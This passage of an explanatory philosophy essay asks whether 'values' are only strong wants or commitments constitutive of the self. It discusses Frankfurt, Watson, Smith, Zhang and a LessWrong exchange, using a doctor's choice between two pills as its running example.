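# Two meanings of "values": what a person wants, and what a person must want in order to be themselves

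## What are the two things people mean by "values"?

People use the word "values" in two senses. In the first, a person's values are whatever they want for its own sake, such as a happy marriage or a good garden. In the second, a person's values are the commitments without which, as people often put it, they would no longer be themselves. Philosophers working in ethics and moral psychology disagree about whether values in the second sense are anything more than especially important wants.

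Suppose a doctor wants to win a research prize. She also refuses to lie to her patients, even when a lie would spare everyone distress. Someone offers her a pill whose only effect is to end her desire for the prize. She takes it, perhaps with some relief, because the desire keeps her awake and she can imagine a good life without it. She is then offered a second pill that would end her unwillingness to lie to patients. She refuses it because, she says, she would no longer be herself.

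Strength of feeling doesn't explain the difference. On most days she thinks far more about the prize than about honesty, and she may not feel anything about honesty until a frightened patient asks for a prognosis. Her refusal alone doesn't prove much either, because wanting something usually gives a person a reason to keep wanting it. Someone who wants children would probably turn down a pill that removed the wish, if only because they would then be less likely to have children. The doctor instead explains her refusal by talking about who she would be afterwards.

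### Desires, preferences and identity

A desire, or want, is a state that disposes someone to bring something about or to be drawn to it. It need not feel like a craving. The doctor wants her pension fund to stay solvent, though she thinks about it only once a year.

An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. The doctor wants the ethics committee to meet on Tuesday because her trial cannot start until it does, and if the trial could start anyway, she would stop caring about Tuesday. A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake. People can want the same thing in both ways, but in the example the doctor must want both the prize and to avoid lying at least partly for their own sake. Otherwise the two pills would only show that people give up means more readily than ends.

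To prefer something is to rank it above an alternative, so a person can prefer one of two painful operations while desiring neither.

"Herself" could refer to numerical or practical identity. Numerical identity is being the same individual over time, even if one's character changes. On the ordinary view, the woman who swallowed the second pill would still be the same individual, with the same medical licence, mortgage and childhood memories. Practical identity is a description under which a person values themselves and finds life worth living, such as parent or doctor. The doctor's stated reason sounds like a claim about numerical identity, but a more modest reading is that she would lose a practical identity, that of a doctor whose patients can believe her. A constitutive commitment is a value that a person must hold to be who they are, so the "must" is clear only if we know what "who they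 are" means.

### Rankings and guiding goals

When economists talk about what someone values, they usually mean a ranking of options. The notation x ≽ y means that the person likes x at least as much as y. The ranking is complete if, for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. If there are finitely many options and the ranking is complete and transitive, a utility function can always represent it by assigning a number u(x) to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. In this basic version, the numbers carry no information beyond the order.

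The doctor could win the prize honestly, miss it honestly, or win it by lying to patients about the risks of a trial. She ranks these options in that order, so the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A colleague who cares nothing for honesty but is terrified of losing his licence could have the same ranking. Adding the second pill as an option doesn't help much to tell them apart, because he would refuse it too, since his honest habits keep him out of trouble.

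In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preference rankings record what someone chooses but not why. In their example, a ranking that puts career before relationships looks the same whether the person chose out of ambition or because of social pressure. They call for "thick models of value" that can represent people's reasons.

Social psychologists give the word a more specific meaning. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He treats them as beliefs that are inseparable from emotion and that people use to judge actions, policies and one another. He derives ten values from people's biological needs, the requirements of social interaction and what groups need to survive. The ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism,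 achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought might be missing, but no eleventh value emerged from the analyses. This is some evidence that the list is complete, though Schwartz grants that no test could settle the question.

The doctor's prize belongs under achievement, which Schwartz describes as personal success through showing competence by social standards. Her honesty is harder to place because it depends on her motive. If she is honest for her patients' sake, it looks like benevolence. If she is honest to stay out of trouble, it looks more like conformity, since Schwartz separates the two partly by whether the motive is internal or a wish to avoid bad outcomes for oneself. His scheme therefore includes some of the reasons behind a person's values, which a ranking alone leaves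 out.

It is less clear that Schwartz's scheme has room for the second sense of "values". He writes that people's value priorities "characterize them as individuals", but a trait can characterise someone who could lose it and still be themselves. He also reports that people typically adapt their values to their circumstances, giving more importance to those they can easily attain and less to those that circumstances block. Power and security are exceptions, and matter more to people who lack them. People whose jobs allow them freedom of choice come to rate self-direction higher and conformity lower. It would be odd to say that a clerk who moved into such a job, and whose priorities shifted a little, had stopped being herself. Both of the doctor's values appear on Schwartz's scale, which measures how important each one is to her but not whether she could give one up and still be who she is.

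### "What do you value?" and "What are your values?"

Everyday speech distinguishes between these two meanings, but rankings and questionnaires mostly don't. Someone can admit "I don't always live up to my values" without contradicting themselves, even though they presumably wanted to do what they did instead.

John Wentworth's post *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) led to an argument about this on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth wanted to talk about the goals inside a mind without assuming the mathematics of utility functions, and he proposed that our values are, roughly, "the yumminess or yearning we feel when imagining something". His examples include a working mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds, a great night of dancing, and particular dishes at particular restaurants. He treats the feeling as a way of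 detecting values, and thinks people can be wrong about what they value. They sometimes find in hindsight that they valued a thing much less than they had thought. When a commenter asked whether the values are the feelings or the things that cause them, Wentworth said that, speaking loosely, he meant the things.

He was mainly concerned with a different contrast, between values in this sense and goodness, which he takes to be whatever messages people spread about what others should value. He argues that much of goodness fits rather badly with what actual people yearn for.

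Steven Byrnes replied that what Wentworth calls "values" is closer to what people ordinarily call "desires", and that the contrast between private yearning and public message overlooks norms that a person has taken from others and made their own. His example is a twelve-year-old girl who has learned from older teenagers and celebrities that a crop top with giant sweatpants looks wonderful. She is deeply enthusiastic about the look and would feel insulted if told she was only copying, but she rolls her eyes at her parents' view that kindness is a virtue.

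A second commenter agreed with Byrnes and distinguished "What do you value?", which is roughly about what someone finds desirable, from "What are your values?", which is about something like their ethical principles. Helping sick friends is a considered and endorsed value for this commenter, but the thought of buying groceries and driving them to a sick friend brings no yearning and mostly feels annoying. To say that helping sick friends therefore isn't one of the commenter's values would be to use the word in a fairly unusual way.

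The same commenter overstated how often philosophers use "values" to mean ethical principles, claiming that they nearly always do. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley works with an approach on which it is good for a person to realise the goals, activities and relationships they strongly and stably identify with. Playing the violin could be one of these, and it is not an ethical principle. A violinist might refuse a pill that would make them stop caring about music for the same reason the doctor has. So constitutive commitments need not be moral, though the doctor's is. They also differ from the norms Byrnes had in mind, since the twelve-year-old will most likely have moved on from the sweatpants within a year or two and will still be the same girl in every sense that matters to her.

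Wentworth accepted part of the criticism. He did not mean to deny that people make social norms their own. He answered that the style is one of the girl's values if she yearns for the style itself, wherever she got it from. If she is moved by social anxiety or a longing for other people to like her, the style is not one of her values, though being liked may be. He wants to rule out cases where people profess or act out a value because others told them they should, or because they reasoned that they should, without feeling the yearning. On the choice of word, he said only that he had expected Byrnes to raise the point and had not yet fully absorbed it.

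This handles the case of the twelve-year-old better than the case of the sick friend. Wentworth could say that the shopping is only a means, and that the yearning comes from the thought of the friend getting well. That may be true, but the commenter counted helping as a value because they had thought about it and endorsed it, without checking how it felt. The complaint about usage also has some force by Wentworth's own standard, because his post opens by arguing that nobody gets to redefine a common word by stipulation.

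Another commenter pressed harder by comparing a heroin addict and a gay man who both live among people who disapprove of what they long for. Wentworth's two terms describe both cases the same way, as a yearning in conflict with social messages. The commenter thought any adequate account should distinguish them, and located the difference in the men's higher-order desires, meaning what each wants to want.

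Elsewhere in the thread, Wentworth wrote that drugs already let people overwrite their values, and that he would think about future ways of doing so much as he thinks about heroin now. People typically want to avoid such a change, given their current values, but once it has happened he sees no particular reason, from the first-person point of view, to undo it. On this view, the doctor has some reason to avoid each pill, and no reason to go back once she has swallowed either. Wentworth could explain why she takes one and refuses the other by saying that sleep matters more to her than the prize, while nothing on offer matters more to her than honesty. In that case the pills differ only in how much she stands to lose by her own lights, and when she says she would no longer be herself, she is dramatically describing a very large loss.

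Some writers would rather not use the word "values". *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, another post from the same circle, recommends talking instead about preferences, or a subset of them such as those that stay consistent over time. Consistency over time won't isolate the second sense, though, since the doctor may have wanted her prize since she was a student. A commenter on an earlier post, *We Don't Know Our Own Values*, doubted that the word refers to anything, arguing that desires shift as people learn and think, but that this does not show they converge on a thing called "our values". Philosophers of science have similar trouble with the word. In *Values in Science*, Elliott and Korf suggest treating talk about values as a patchwork of related discourses and choosing the concept that fits the purpose.

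Which concept to use in the doctor's case depends on two questions. One is whether "values" in the second sense are a different kind of attitude from desires, or only desires that are unusually strong, stable or well protected by other desires. The reply Wentworth could give shows how far someone can get by treating them as only desires.

The other is whether such commitments make a person's values any less arbitrary, where "arbitrary" could mean lacking a reason, being an accident of upbringing or being open to change at will. A commenter asked Wentworth about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals in a society that teaches him it is wrong. Wentworth said the sadist would still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. But he granted that if nearly all humans enjoyed such torture, then by their own values they should do a lot of it. If values are whatever sets off yearning,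 the definition doesn't limit what they could be. A commitment that someone cannot lose without ceasing to be themselves looks less like an accident of taste. But a sadist could say of his cruelty, as the doctor says of her honesty, that he would not be himself without it.

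## Is valuing something just a way of wanting it?

On the simplest account, to value something is to want it. The philosopher R. B. Perry held a view of this kind in *General Theory of Value*. He thought whatever someone takes an interest in has value for that reason alone, and he counted liking, desire, will and seeking as forms of interest. More recently, John Wentworth made a similar proposal, that our values are roughly what we yearn for. If views like these are right, the doctor values her prize and her honesty in the same way, and the only difference can be how much she wants each.

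Gary Watson argues in *Free Agency* (1975) that people can want things they don't value at all. He gives the examples of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson thinks the mother doesn't value her child's drowning and the player doesn't value his opponent's injury, even though they want these things in spite of themselves.

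A defender of the simple view could say that the player does value the blow a little, and that other things he values outweigh it. Decision theorists would write this down by giving each possible outcome o a value V(o) and scoring each action a by its expected desirability:

D(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the player does a, and the sum is over all outcomes. The defender might put the value of a direct hit at −48, made up of +2 for the satisfaction and −50 for the injury and the police. Watson denies that there is any +2. He thinks the player places no positive value on hurting the man, rather than a small one that the injury and the police outweigh.

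The player may behave the same way on either description, so watching him won't show which is correct. The descriptions differ on whether he gives anything up by holding back. Watson illustrates this with two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but he sees some good in sex and counts going without it as a loss, if a small one. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He doesn't treat them as even a weak reason to do anything, so from his point of view he loses nothing by abstaining.

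Watson admits that such complete estrangement may be rare outside momentary impulses. Even the man who blames the devil might have to grant that giving in would be pleasant. Watson also grants that any desire can supply a kind of reason, because leaving it unsatisfied may cause suffering. But that is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would. The doctor's ambition is partly like this, because to the extent that she wants to win so she can finally sleep, the pill would serve her as well as the prize.

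One good counterexample, however rare, is enough to refute a definition, but wanting and valuing also differ in more ordinary cases. The doctor may desire the prize more strongly than honesty and still rank honesty higher. "What she most wants" can mean what she desires most strongly or what she values most, and the simple view allows only the first meaning.

### Wanting to want

If wanting something isn't enough for valuing it, the simplest fix is to require further wants. Harry Frankfurt provided the ideas for this in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson reprinted in his anthology *Free Will* (1982).

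Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires, which he calls second-order desires. He uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, or would move them if they acted. A second-order volition is a kind of second-order desire in which the person wants a particular desire to be their will. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no such volition is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and might sensibly make sure he can't.

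Two of Frankfurt's addicts have the same physical condition, and both always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he also has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition: he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he loses, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which one moves him. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions are essential to being a person, and he counts animals and very young children as wantons.

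Frankfurt adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. This man's will is not free, since he would act on the craving whether or not he wanted to have it. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own. The LessWrong commenter who appealed to what the heroin addict and the gay man each want to want was reasoning similarly.

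Frankfurt was writing about freedom and personhood, and he later argued that his account of which desires are a person's own could not explain what valuing is. David Lewis did use higher-order desire to explain valuing, in a paper for *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989). His larger aim was to define a value, and his schematic definition is that values are exactly those things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He therefore needs an account of valuing, and the definition would be circular if valuing something meant believing that it is a value. His answer, as Zhang summarises it in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, is that to value something is to desire to desire it.

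This account fits the example of the two pills. The doctor wants the prize but would rather not want it, so she doesn't value it. She wants to avoid lying and wants to keep that desire, so she values honesty.

Taken literally, though, the formula also implies that Frankfurt's physician values taking the drug, since he desires to desire it. The doctor would pose a similar problem if her ambition stopped keeping her awake and instead got her into the laboratory on dull mornings. She would then want to keep the ambition because it was useful, but it would be strange if that were enough to make her value the prize rather than merely want it. A defender of Lewis could require that the person want the desire for its own sake, which would rule out both cases. Requiring one of Frankfurt's volitions instead would rule out the physician, because he doesn't want the craving to move him, but not the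 doctor, who wants her ambition to get her to work.

### Why should the higher-order desire have the last word?

Restricting values to things a person wants for their own sake leaves a deeper problem. The doctor wants the prize, but she also wants to be rid of that desire. These two desires conflict, and it is not clear why she should identify with the second just because it is about the first.

Watson presses this point by asking whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires. Nothing in the definitions prevents a person from having desires about their desires without caring which of those second-order desires prevails. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so including them in a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them a special status. Appealing to a third-order desire to back the second-order one raises the same question about the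 third, and so on.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it without being arbitrary, by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire. Suppose someone wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want that, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise. Frankfurt says that his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders at once.

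Watson calls this reply either lame or a change of subject. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider any higher-order desires, stopping there is arbitrary. If it is something more, the explanation rests on commitment rather than on the hierarchy of desires. A person can also commit to a course of action directly, without forming desires about their desires.

Frankfurt's reply answers only one of two worries. The first is that identifying with a desire would require an endless series of mental acts. The man at his desk shows that it needn't, since he can be wholehearted without having considered his fourth-order desires. The second worry is about authority, or why his being wholehearted makes the desire to work more truly his than a daydream that keeps interrupting it. Frankfurt allows that a person may be capricious and irresponsible in forming second-order volitions, and says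 that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. It is hard to see how a capricious preference could have authority over other preferences just because it is about them.

Frankfurt later required that the person be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning that they have no aversion to it at a still higher level. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, report that many philosophers found this insufficient too, because a desire might meet this condition and still be arbitrary or unrelated to what the person values.

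Watson thinks Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires to act on, and they may settle on something they had no previous desire to do. Suppose the doctor concludes that she ought to tell a patient how bad his prognosis is. Her reasons for telling him are also reasons to want her desire to tell him, rather than her wish to avoid a scene, to determine what she does. So she will have the second-order volition Frankfurt describes, but she will have it because of her judgement about what to do.

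### Judging that something is worth wanting

Watson's own account begins from that judgement. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if they were thinking calmly and without self-deception. He admits that most people don't really have an articulate plan of this sort. But everyone has some long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend.

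Watson then distinguishes two systems in a person's mind. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with the person's factual beliefs and probability estimates, lead them to conclude that they should, on balance, take a certain action. The motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move them to act. The two overlap a good deal, because valuing something partly consists in wanting it. If someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in the right circumstances, that would count against their having it. But the overlap may be incomplete. Watson thinks we regard a kleptomaniac's theft as unfree because the desire to steal operates independently of the kleptomaniac's judgement about what to do.

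He presents this as a disagreement between Plato and Hume. In the view he draws from Hume, reason calculates the probabilities and the expected value, but the values V(o) come from somewhere else. In the view he draws from Plato, reason also determines what the values should be, and to think something is good is already to want it. Appetites and passions are a separate source of motivation, and they can persist whether or not the person thinks their objects are good.

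Watson distinguishes desires by their source and their role in a person's life, not by what they are for. Someone can want to eat because they are hungry, because they want to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. Similarly, the doctor and her frightened colleague rank their options the same way, but he wants to avoid lying because he fears losing his licence, while she wants to avoid it because of a judgement about what she owes her patients.

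Attitudes that come from upbringing are a harder case, because they often sound like judgements. Watson describes someone trained to think that divorce is always wrong, who still shrinks from it though they no longer see any justification for staying married. He says this person does not value avoiding divorce, even if they would feel guilty about divorcing and describe it in moral terms. Likewise, for honesty to be one of the doctor's values, she would have to be able to defend it. It wouldn't be one if it were just a reflex she had learned at a strict school and no longer saw any point in.

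Thorough enough conditioning could instill a person's value judgements as well as their desires. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson objects that citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them from birth, might have the second-order volitions Frankfurt describes. He adds in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own essay.

Michael Smith, another contributor to the 1989 symposium, explains judgements of worth in terms of belief, which makes their link with motivation puzzling. He sets out three claims that all look plausible: judging an option desirable is having a belief about it, anyone who makes such a judgement thereby has some motivation to act on it, and motivation requires desire. Together the claims imply a necessary connection between a belief and a desire, but believing that something is so and wanting to act on it seem quite different.

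Smith doesn't want to solve this by cutting the link with motivation. People deliberate in order to act, and he asks what further thought could move someone who could coherently say, "This option is desirable, but so what?" Adding a general desire to do whatever is desirable doesn't help much. That desire would have to connect with deliberation through another judgement, that it is desirable to do desirable things, and one could then ask why this judgement should move anyone if the first one didn't. This resembles Watson's regress, with judgements in place of desires.

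Smith's solution is to weaken the link between valuing and wanting. On his view, someone who judges an option desirable either has some motivation to take it or is irrational. The second possibility covers cases described by Michael Stocker, who pointed out that people who are tired, ill or in despair can see all the good they could achieve and have no desire to achieve it. At the end of a thirty-hour shift, the doctor may be sure that she should sit down with a patient and explain his scan, yet have no desire to do it. Smith would call her irrational only in the sense that tiredness, illness and despair don't interfere with the psychology of a perfectly rational agent.

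In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith went on to argue for a purely cognitive account of valuing, on which to value something is to believe it desirable. He also defended the view that to believe something desirable is to believe that a desire for it would survive experience, information and reflection. On this account, the exhausted doctor still values honesty because she still believes it desirable, even though she no longer feels any yearning for it.

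### Judging without valuing, and valuing without judging

The belief account has an obvious difficulty, which is that people judge many things to be good that they don't value. In an example from Zhang, a music lover learns in a college course that death metal has distinctive musical merit. She goes to several concerts to understand it better, decides that the music isn't worth the headaches, and never listens to it again. She still believes that death metal is good, but it would be odd to say that she values it.

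Zhang's explanation is that she accepted the verdict on other people's authority and isn't sensitive to the music's merits in the way its fans are. That may be true of her, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the doctor might understand from her own close reading why a rival's work on kidney disease is excellent and still have no attachment to it.

Smith faces a related objection from Philippa Foot, who compared moral requirements with those of etiquette. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person letter in the third person. Someone may know this rule and have no interest in following it, and nobody would call them irrational. Smith agrees that recognising a norm is different from embracing it, and that his argument from deliberation doesn't by itself show that moral judgement requires embracing one.

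Watson later took a similar view. Zhang notes that in 1987, twelve years after *Free Agency*, Watson argued that valuing a thing is different from judging it good. This is a substantial concession, because his reply to Frankfurt had relied on judgements of worth having an authority that mere desires lack. If a person can fail to value what she judges to be good, then Watson's question about second-order desires also applies to her judgement, and we can ask why it, among everything else in her mind, should count as where she stands.

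Cases in the other direction are more controversial. The philosopher Robbie Kubala uses guilty pleasures such as trashy television to argue that valuing something doesn't require believing it is valuable. Suppose the doctor never misses a certain dating show and would be upset if it were cancelled, but thinks it has no merit and that almost anything else would be a better way to spend her evening. The dispute is over whether she values the show.

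Watson's 1975 essay contains a possible reply. He noticed that we value some activities only because we have appetites for them. We think it good to have an appetite for food and to satisfy it, and most of us would be uneasy about a future in which something removed our hunger and we lived on tasteless capsules. The doctor may likewise think it good that she enjoys silly television, without thinking the television itself is any good. If so, she does make a favourable judgement, but about her enjoyment. But she might enjoy the show without any view on whether enjoying it is good. A supporter of Watson would then have to either deny that she values it or stretch "judgement" to cover any liking at all.

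### Adding the pieces together

Several philosophers have responded by asking for more than one ingredient.

Michael Bratman appeals to planning. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his account, a desire counts as someone's own when they have a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing reasons. When the doctor decides what to tell volunteers about the risks of her trial, she may have a policy of never counting "this would help me win the prize" as a reason, and of always counting the fact that a statement is false. Unlike a passing desire, a policy coordinates what she does this week with what she did last year. More things also seem worth pursuing than anyone could fit into a life, and Bratman thinks policies settle which of them a person will take into account. So the music lover can grant that death metal is good without having a policy of giving it any weight.

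Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that a policy is enough. They ask whether someone could have a policy of treating a desire as a source of reasons while believing that it isn't one. If so, they suspect that the policy doesn't make the desire the person's own in any important sense. If not, they suspect that having the policy already amounts to believing that the desire provides reasons, so Bratman has brought in the judgement of worth he hoped to do without. The first objection has force when the person believes the desire provides no reasons, like a doctor who keeps following a hospital rule she thinks is pointless. It has less force when the person has no settled opinion, which is presumably true of many people who have such policies.

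In a 2010 essay, Samuel Scheffler adds an emotional component. He treats valuing something as a combination of believing it valuable, being vulnerable to emotions about it that one regards as warranted, and being disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. The music lover lacks the emotional component, since she wouldn't mind if the last death metal band broke up. The doctor has it even though she feels nothing about honesty on most days, because it depends on how she would feel if she found that she had misled someone.

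Sayre-McCord and Smith propose a simpler account, on which a person values something when they desire it and believe that it is good or desirable. Smith gives up his earlier view that the belief is enough, since someone with no desire for a thing doesn't count as valuing it. Against Frankfurt's followers, they imagine a person who has a desire and wants it to move her to act, but who thinks that one or both of these desires would not survive rational scrutiny. They find it hard to believe that she values what she wants, and this seems right. People sometimes hold on to an infatuation, for example, even though they know it would not survive careful thought.

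Their definition rules out the unhappy mother's urge and the death metal lessons, but it may still count too many things as values. Zhang describes a woman called Peta, who thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious and a surprisingly good source of vitamins. She is eating one now because her friends bet that she would. She desires it and believes it is good, but the desire and the belief are unrelated. Without the bet, she would hardly ever want one. The doctor's frightened colleague could be in the same position. Suppose he reads some moral philosophy and becomes sincerely convinced that honesty is good, while still wanting to avoid lying only to protect his licence. He has the desire and the belief, but he doesn't seem to value honesty.

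Zhang therefore requires that the person desire the thing mainly for the same reasons they judge it good, and that they be open to responding to it emotionally. This excludes Peta and the colleague, and seems a clear improvement.

Some people will object to any definition of valuing that requires a belief, though. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is depriving Jim's owner of her property and making things worse. Sayre-McCord and Smith say that Huck acts freely, because he responds to good evidence of his and Jim's common humanity, but that to be autonomous he would have to act on his values. By their definition he does not value helping Jim, because he thinks it bad. Many readers would say that helping Jim shows what Huck values better than anything he believes about property. It seems fair to count this against the definition, though it may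 be worth accepting in order to exclude the squash player.

### From valuing to being oneself

Of the definitions that make valuing more than wanting, Lewis's implies that the doctor with the two pills merely wants the prize but values honesty. Most of the others need not imply this. She probably thinks good research is worth doing and the prize is a fair mark of it. She would be disappointed to lose, and she counts the deadline for entries as a reason to finish her paper. On the accounts of Scheffler and of Sayre-McCord and Smith, she may well value the prize, even though she takes the first pill.

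Her refusal of the second pill doesn't settle much either. Most of us would turn down a pill that permanently replaced our appetite for food with indifference because, on Watson's account, we judge the appetite worth having. We needn't think that losing it would make us someone else. The doctor could be refusing for the same reason.

Watson does connect values with identity at one point. He writes that a person's evaluations make up the standpoint from which they judge the world, and that nobody can coherently disown all of them at once, because they would have no standpoint left from which to do so. Someone who gave up every normative judgement would forfeit their "identity as an agent". But he allows that a person can disown one set of ends and principles from the standpoint of another. So the doctor could come to reject honesty because, say, she grows convinced that kindness to the dying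 matters more. She must keep some values to be an agent, but the argument doesn't show that honesty has to be one of them.

Sayre-McCord and Smith tie some attitudes much more closely to who a person is, but these attitudes need not be values. They call a desire or belief robust if it is stable under experience, new information and reflection, and fragile if it isn't. A mother might be equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. If a few bad results would shake her belief about the Swans but almost nothing would shake her belief about her son, only the belief about her son is robust, and so only that belief is her own. Robust desires likewise make up a person's distinctive personality. When a student who was a vegetarian socialist a couple of months ago comes home from college a vegan communist,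 her new desires aren't yet her own, however strong they are.

On this view, an alcoholic's desire to drink can be central to who she is, and she couldn't honestly disown it, even if she sincerely wishes it didn't move her. She doesn't value drinking and would be very glad to lose the desire. If she recovered, she would lose something characteristic of her, but that would be a perverse reason to refuse treatment. The two philosophers would agree, since they insist that robustness has no normative significance by itself. Being stable and being valued are different properties, and even a desire that has both could fade over twenty years without anyone thinking that the person no longer existed.

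Zhang answers this question by comparing two more customers in the ice cream shop. Peter comes every Sunday. He wants ice cream sandwiches for the same reasons he thinks they are good, and he would be upset if his health made him stop eating them, but he finds it ridiculous to suggest that his appreciation of them partly constitutes what he is. Petra studies the culture and art of desserts, travels to try new kinds, and considers herself a true connoisseur. Zhang calls Peter's attitude thin valuing and Petra's thick valuing, and holds that they differ in kind, not just in strength. Thick valuing includes everything in thin valuing, with a broader range of emotions, but what the person values also partly constitutes and expresses their practical identity.

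Peter's case shows that a person can meet all the usual conditions for valuing something without it being part of who they are. It is less clear how much Petra's case explains, because thick valuing is defined partly by its connection with practical identity, so the definition can't also explain why her valuing of ice cream is thick and Peter's isn't. Zhang suggests that thick valuings lead people to change themselves and take their lives in different directions, and Peter later becomes a thick valuer after Petra teaches him to broaden his tastes. But if he can acquire the attitude in middle age and still be recognisably Peter, he could presumably lose it again and still be recognisably Peter.

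So even if the doctor values honesty on every one of these accounts, it doesn't follow that she would no longer be herself without it. Her claim needs a further premise about the kind of hold a value must have on someone. Frankfurt later sought that premise in his theory of caring, and Charles Taylor sought it in the idea of strong evaluation.

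## What makes a commitment part of who someone is?

When the doctor says she would no longer be herself without her honesty, she could mean at least three things. She might be unable to bring herself to give it up. Honesty might be one of the standards by which she judges everything else she wants. Or she might think of herself as a doctor whose patients can believe her, and be unable to respect herself as anything else. Harry Frankfurt, Charles Taylor and Christine Korsgaard each developed one of these ideas into a theory. They agree about many ordinary cases but disagree about whether she could give the commitment up and whether she could be wrong about having it.

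### Wanting, caring and loving

Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, describes someone sitting idly at a table who feels like flicking away a crumb and is quite willing to do it. Nothing in them opposes the desire, so by Frankfurt's standards they would flick the crumb of their own free will. Yet in his view they don't care about the desire, even as a low priority, and they wouldn't mind if it disappeared before they acted on it.

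On this account, someone who cares about something wants it and is committed to continuing to want it, at least until they get it. People who care about learning the piano feel they have lapsed if they forget about it for a month, and they look for ways to revive their interest when it fades. Frankfurt's 1971 essay was about which desire a person wants to be moved by when they act. Caring also involves looking ahead, and he thinks it gives people's wants some continuity over time. The doctor has lost a good deal of sleep over her prize, but by this test she doesn't care about it, because she was willing to end the desire before she had won anything.

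People care about too many things for caring to explain her remark about no longer being herself. A man training for a marathon may care enough about finishing it to hire a coach when his enthusiasm flags. If he stops caring the day after the race, nobody would say he has stopped being himself.

The stronger notion in Frankfurt's account is love, by which he means a special way of caring, not romance or infatuation. A person can love another person, a group, a tradition or an ideal, including an ideal that isn't moral. Love is involuntary in that nobody can start or stop loving just by deciding to, though people can sometimes take steps that make it more or less likely. The lover cares about the thing for its own sake and wouldn't accept an equivalent in its place. For example, a father wouldn't accept another child with all his daughter's good qualities as a replacement for her. The lover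 also takes the interests of what he loves as his own, and suffers when it comes to harm.

Frankfurt doesn't think love has to be a response to anything good in its object. Parents find their children valuable because they love them, and can love a child in whom they see no particular merit. "Love is not a conclusion," he says, though it gives the lover reasons. A father who loves his daughter already has a reason to drive her to the station if he believes it would help her.

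Love therefore involves two kinds of necessity. The father can't help loving his daughter, and so when something would help her, he can't help treating that as a powerful, often overriding, reason to do it. He need not feel anything in particular as he does so, just as the doctor feels nothing about honesty on most days. If she loves honesty as an ideal, then when a statement would mislead a patient, she can't help treating that as a strong reason not to make it.

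### Things a person cannot bring themselves to do

In an earlier essay, "On the Necessity of Ideals", Frankfurt describes a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she finds that she can't do it. She hasn't reconsidered the arguments, and nobody is stopping her. Frankfurt had also written about Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said, when the authorities told him to recant, that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant and knew what words to use, but on Frankfurt's view he couldn't bring himself to will it.

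Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity, and the person must endorse it, so the mother has to endorse her own inability and not merely be thwarted by it. "He couldn't have done anything else" is usually an excuse, but Scanlon (2002) observes in *Reasons and Passions* that in Luther's case the same words emphasise how fully the act was his.

Frankfurt concludes that the limits love sets on the will "define what—as active beings—we most intimately and essentially are." He relies on an old idea about essences, which he also uses in other essays. A triangle can be large or small, but it must have three sides, so having three sides is part of what it is to be a triangle. Similarly, the doctor can spend Saturday gardening or reading without much change to her will, but if there are things she can't bring herself to choose, we can learn from them what sort of will she has.

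The comparison with triangles is imperfect. A triangle that loses a side is no longer a triangle, but Frankfurt accepts that love can come and go within a single life. So "essentially" must mean something like essential to the will a person has now. He also thinks that nearly everyone cares about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having at least some contact with other people, and that they can't help it. Necessities this widely shared can't distinguish one person from another. If honesty makes the doctor the particular person she is, it must be one of the more personal loves that come from someone's own makeup and experience.

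### Why an addiction is different

An addict can't resist a craving, and someone who loves something wholeheartedly may be equally unable to resist that love. Frankfurt grants that a craving can be more urgent and relentless than love and affect just as much of a person's life. But he thinks addicts give in because the craving forces them to, with a power that comes from outside their will. People who love something wholeheartedly can't help wanting to be moved by their love, so he considers the power that moves them their own.

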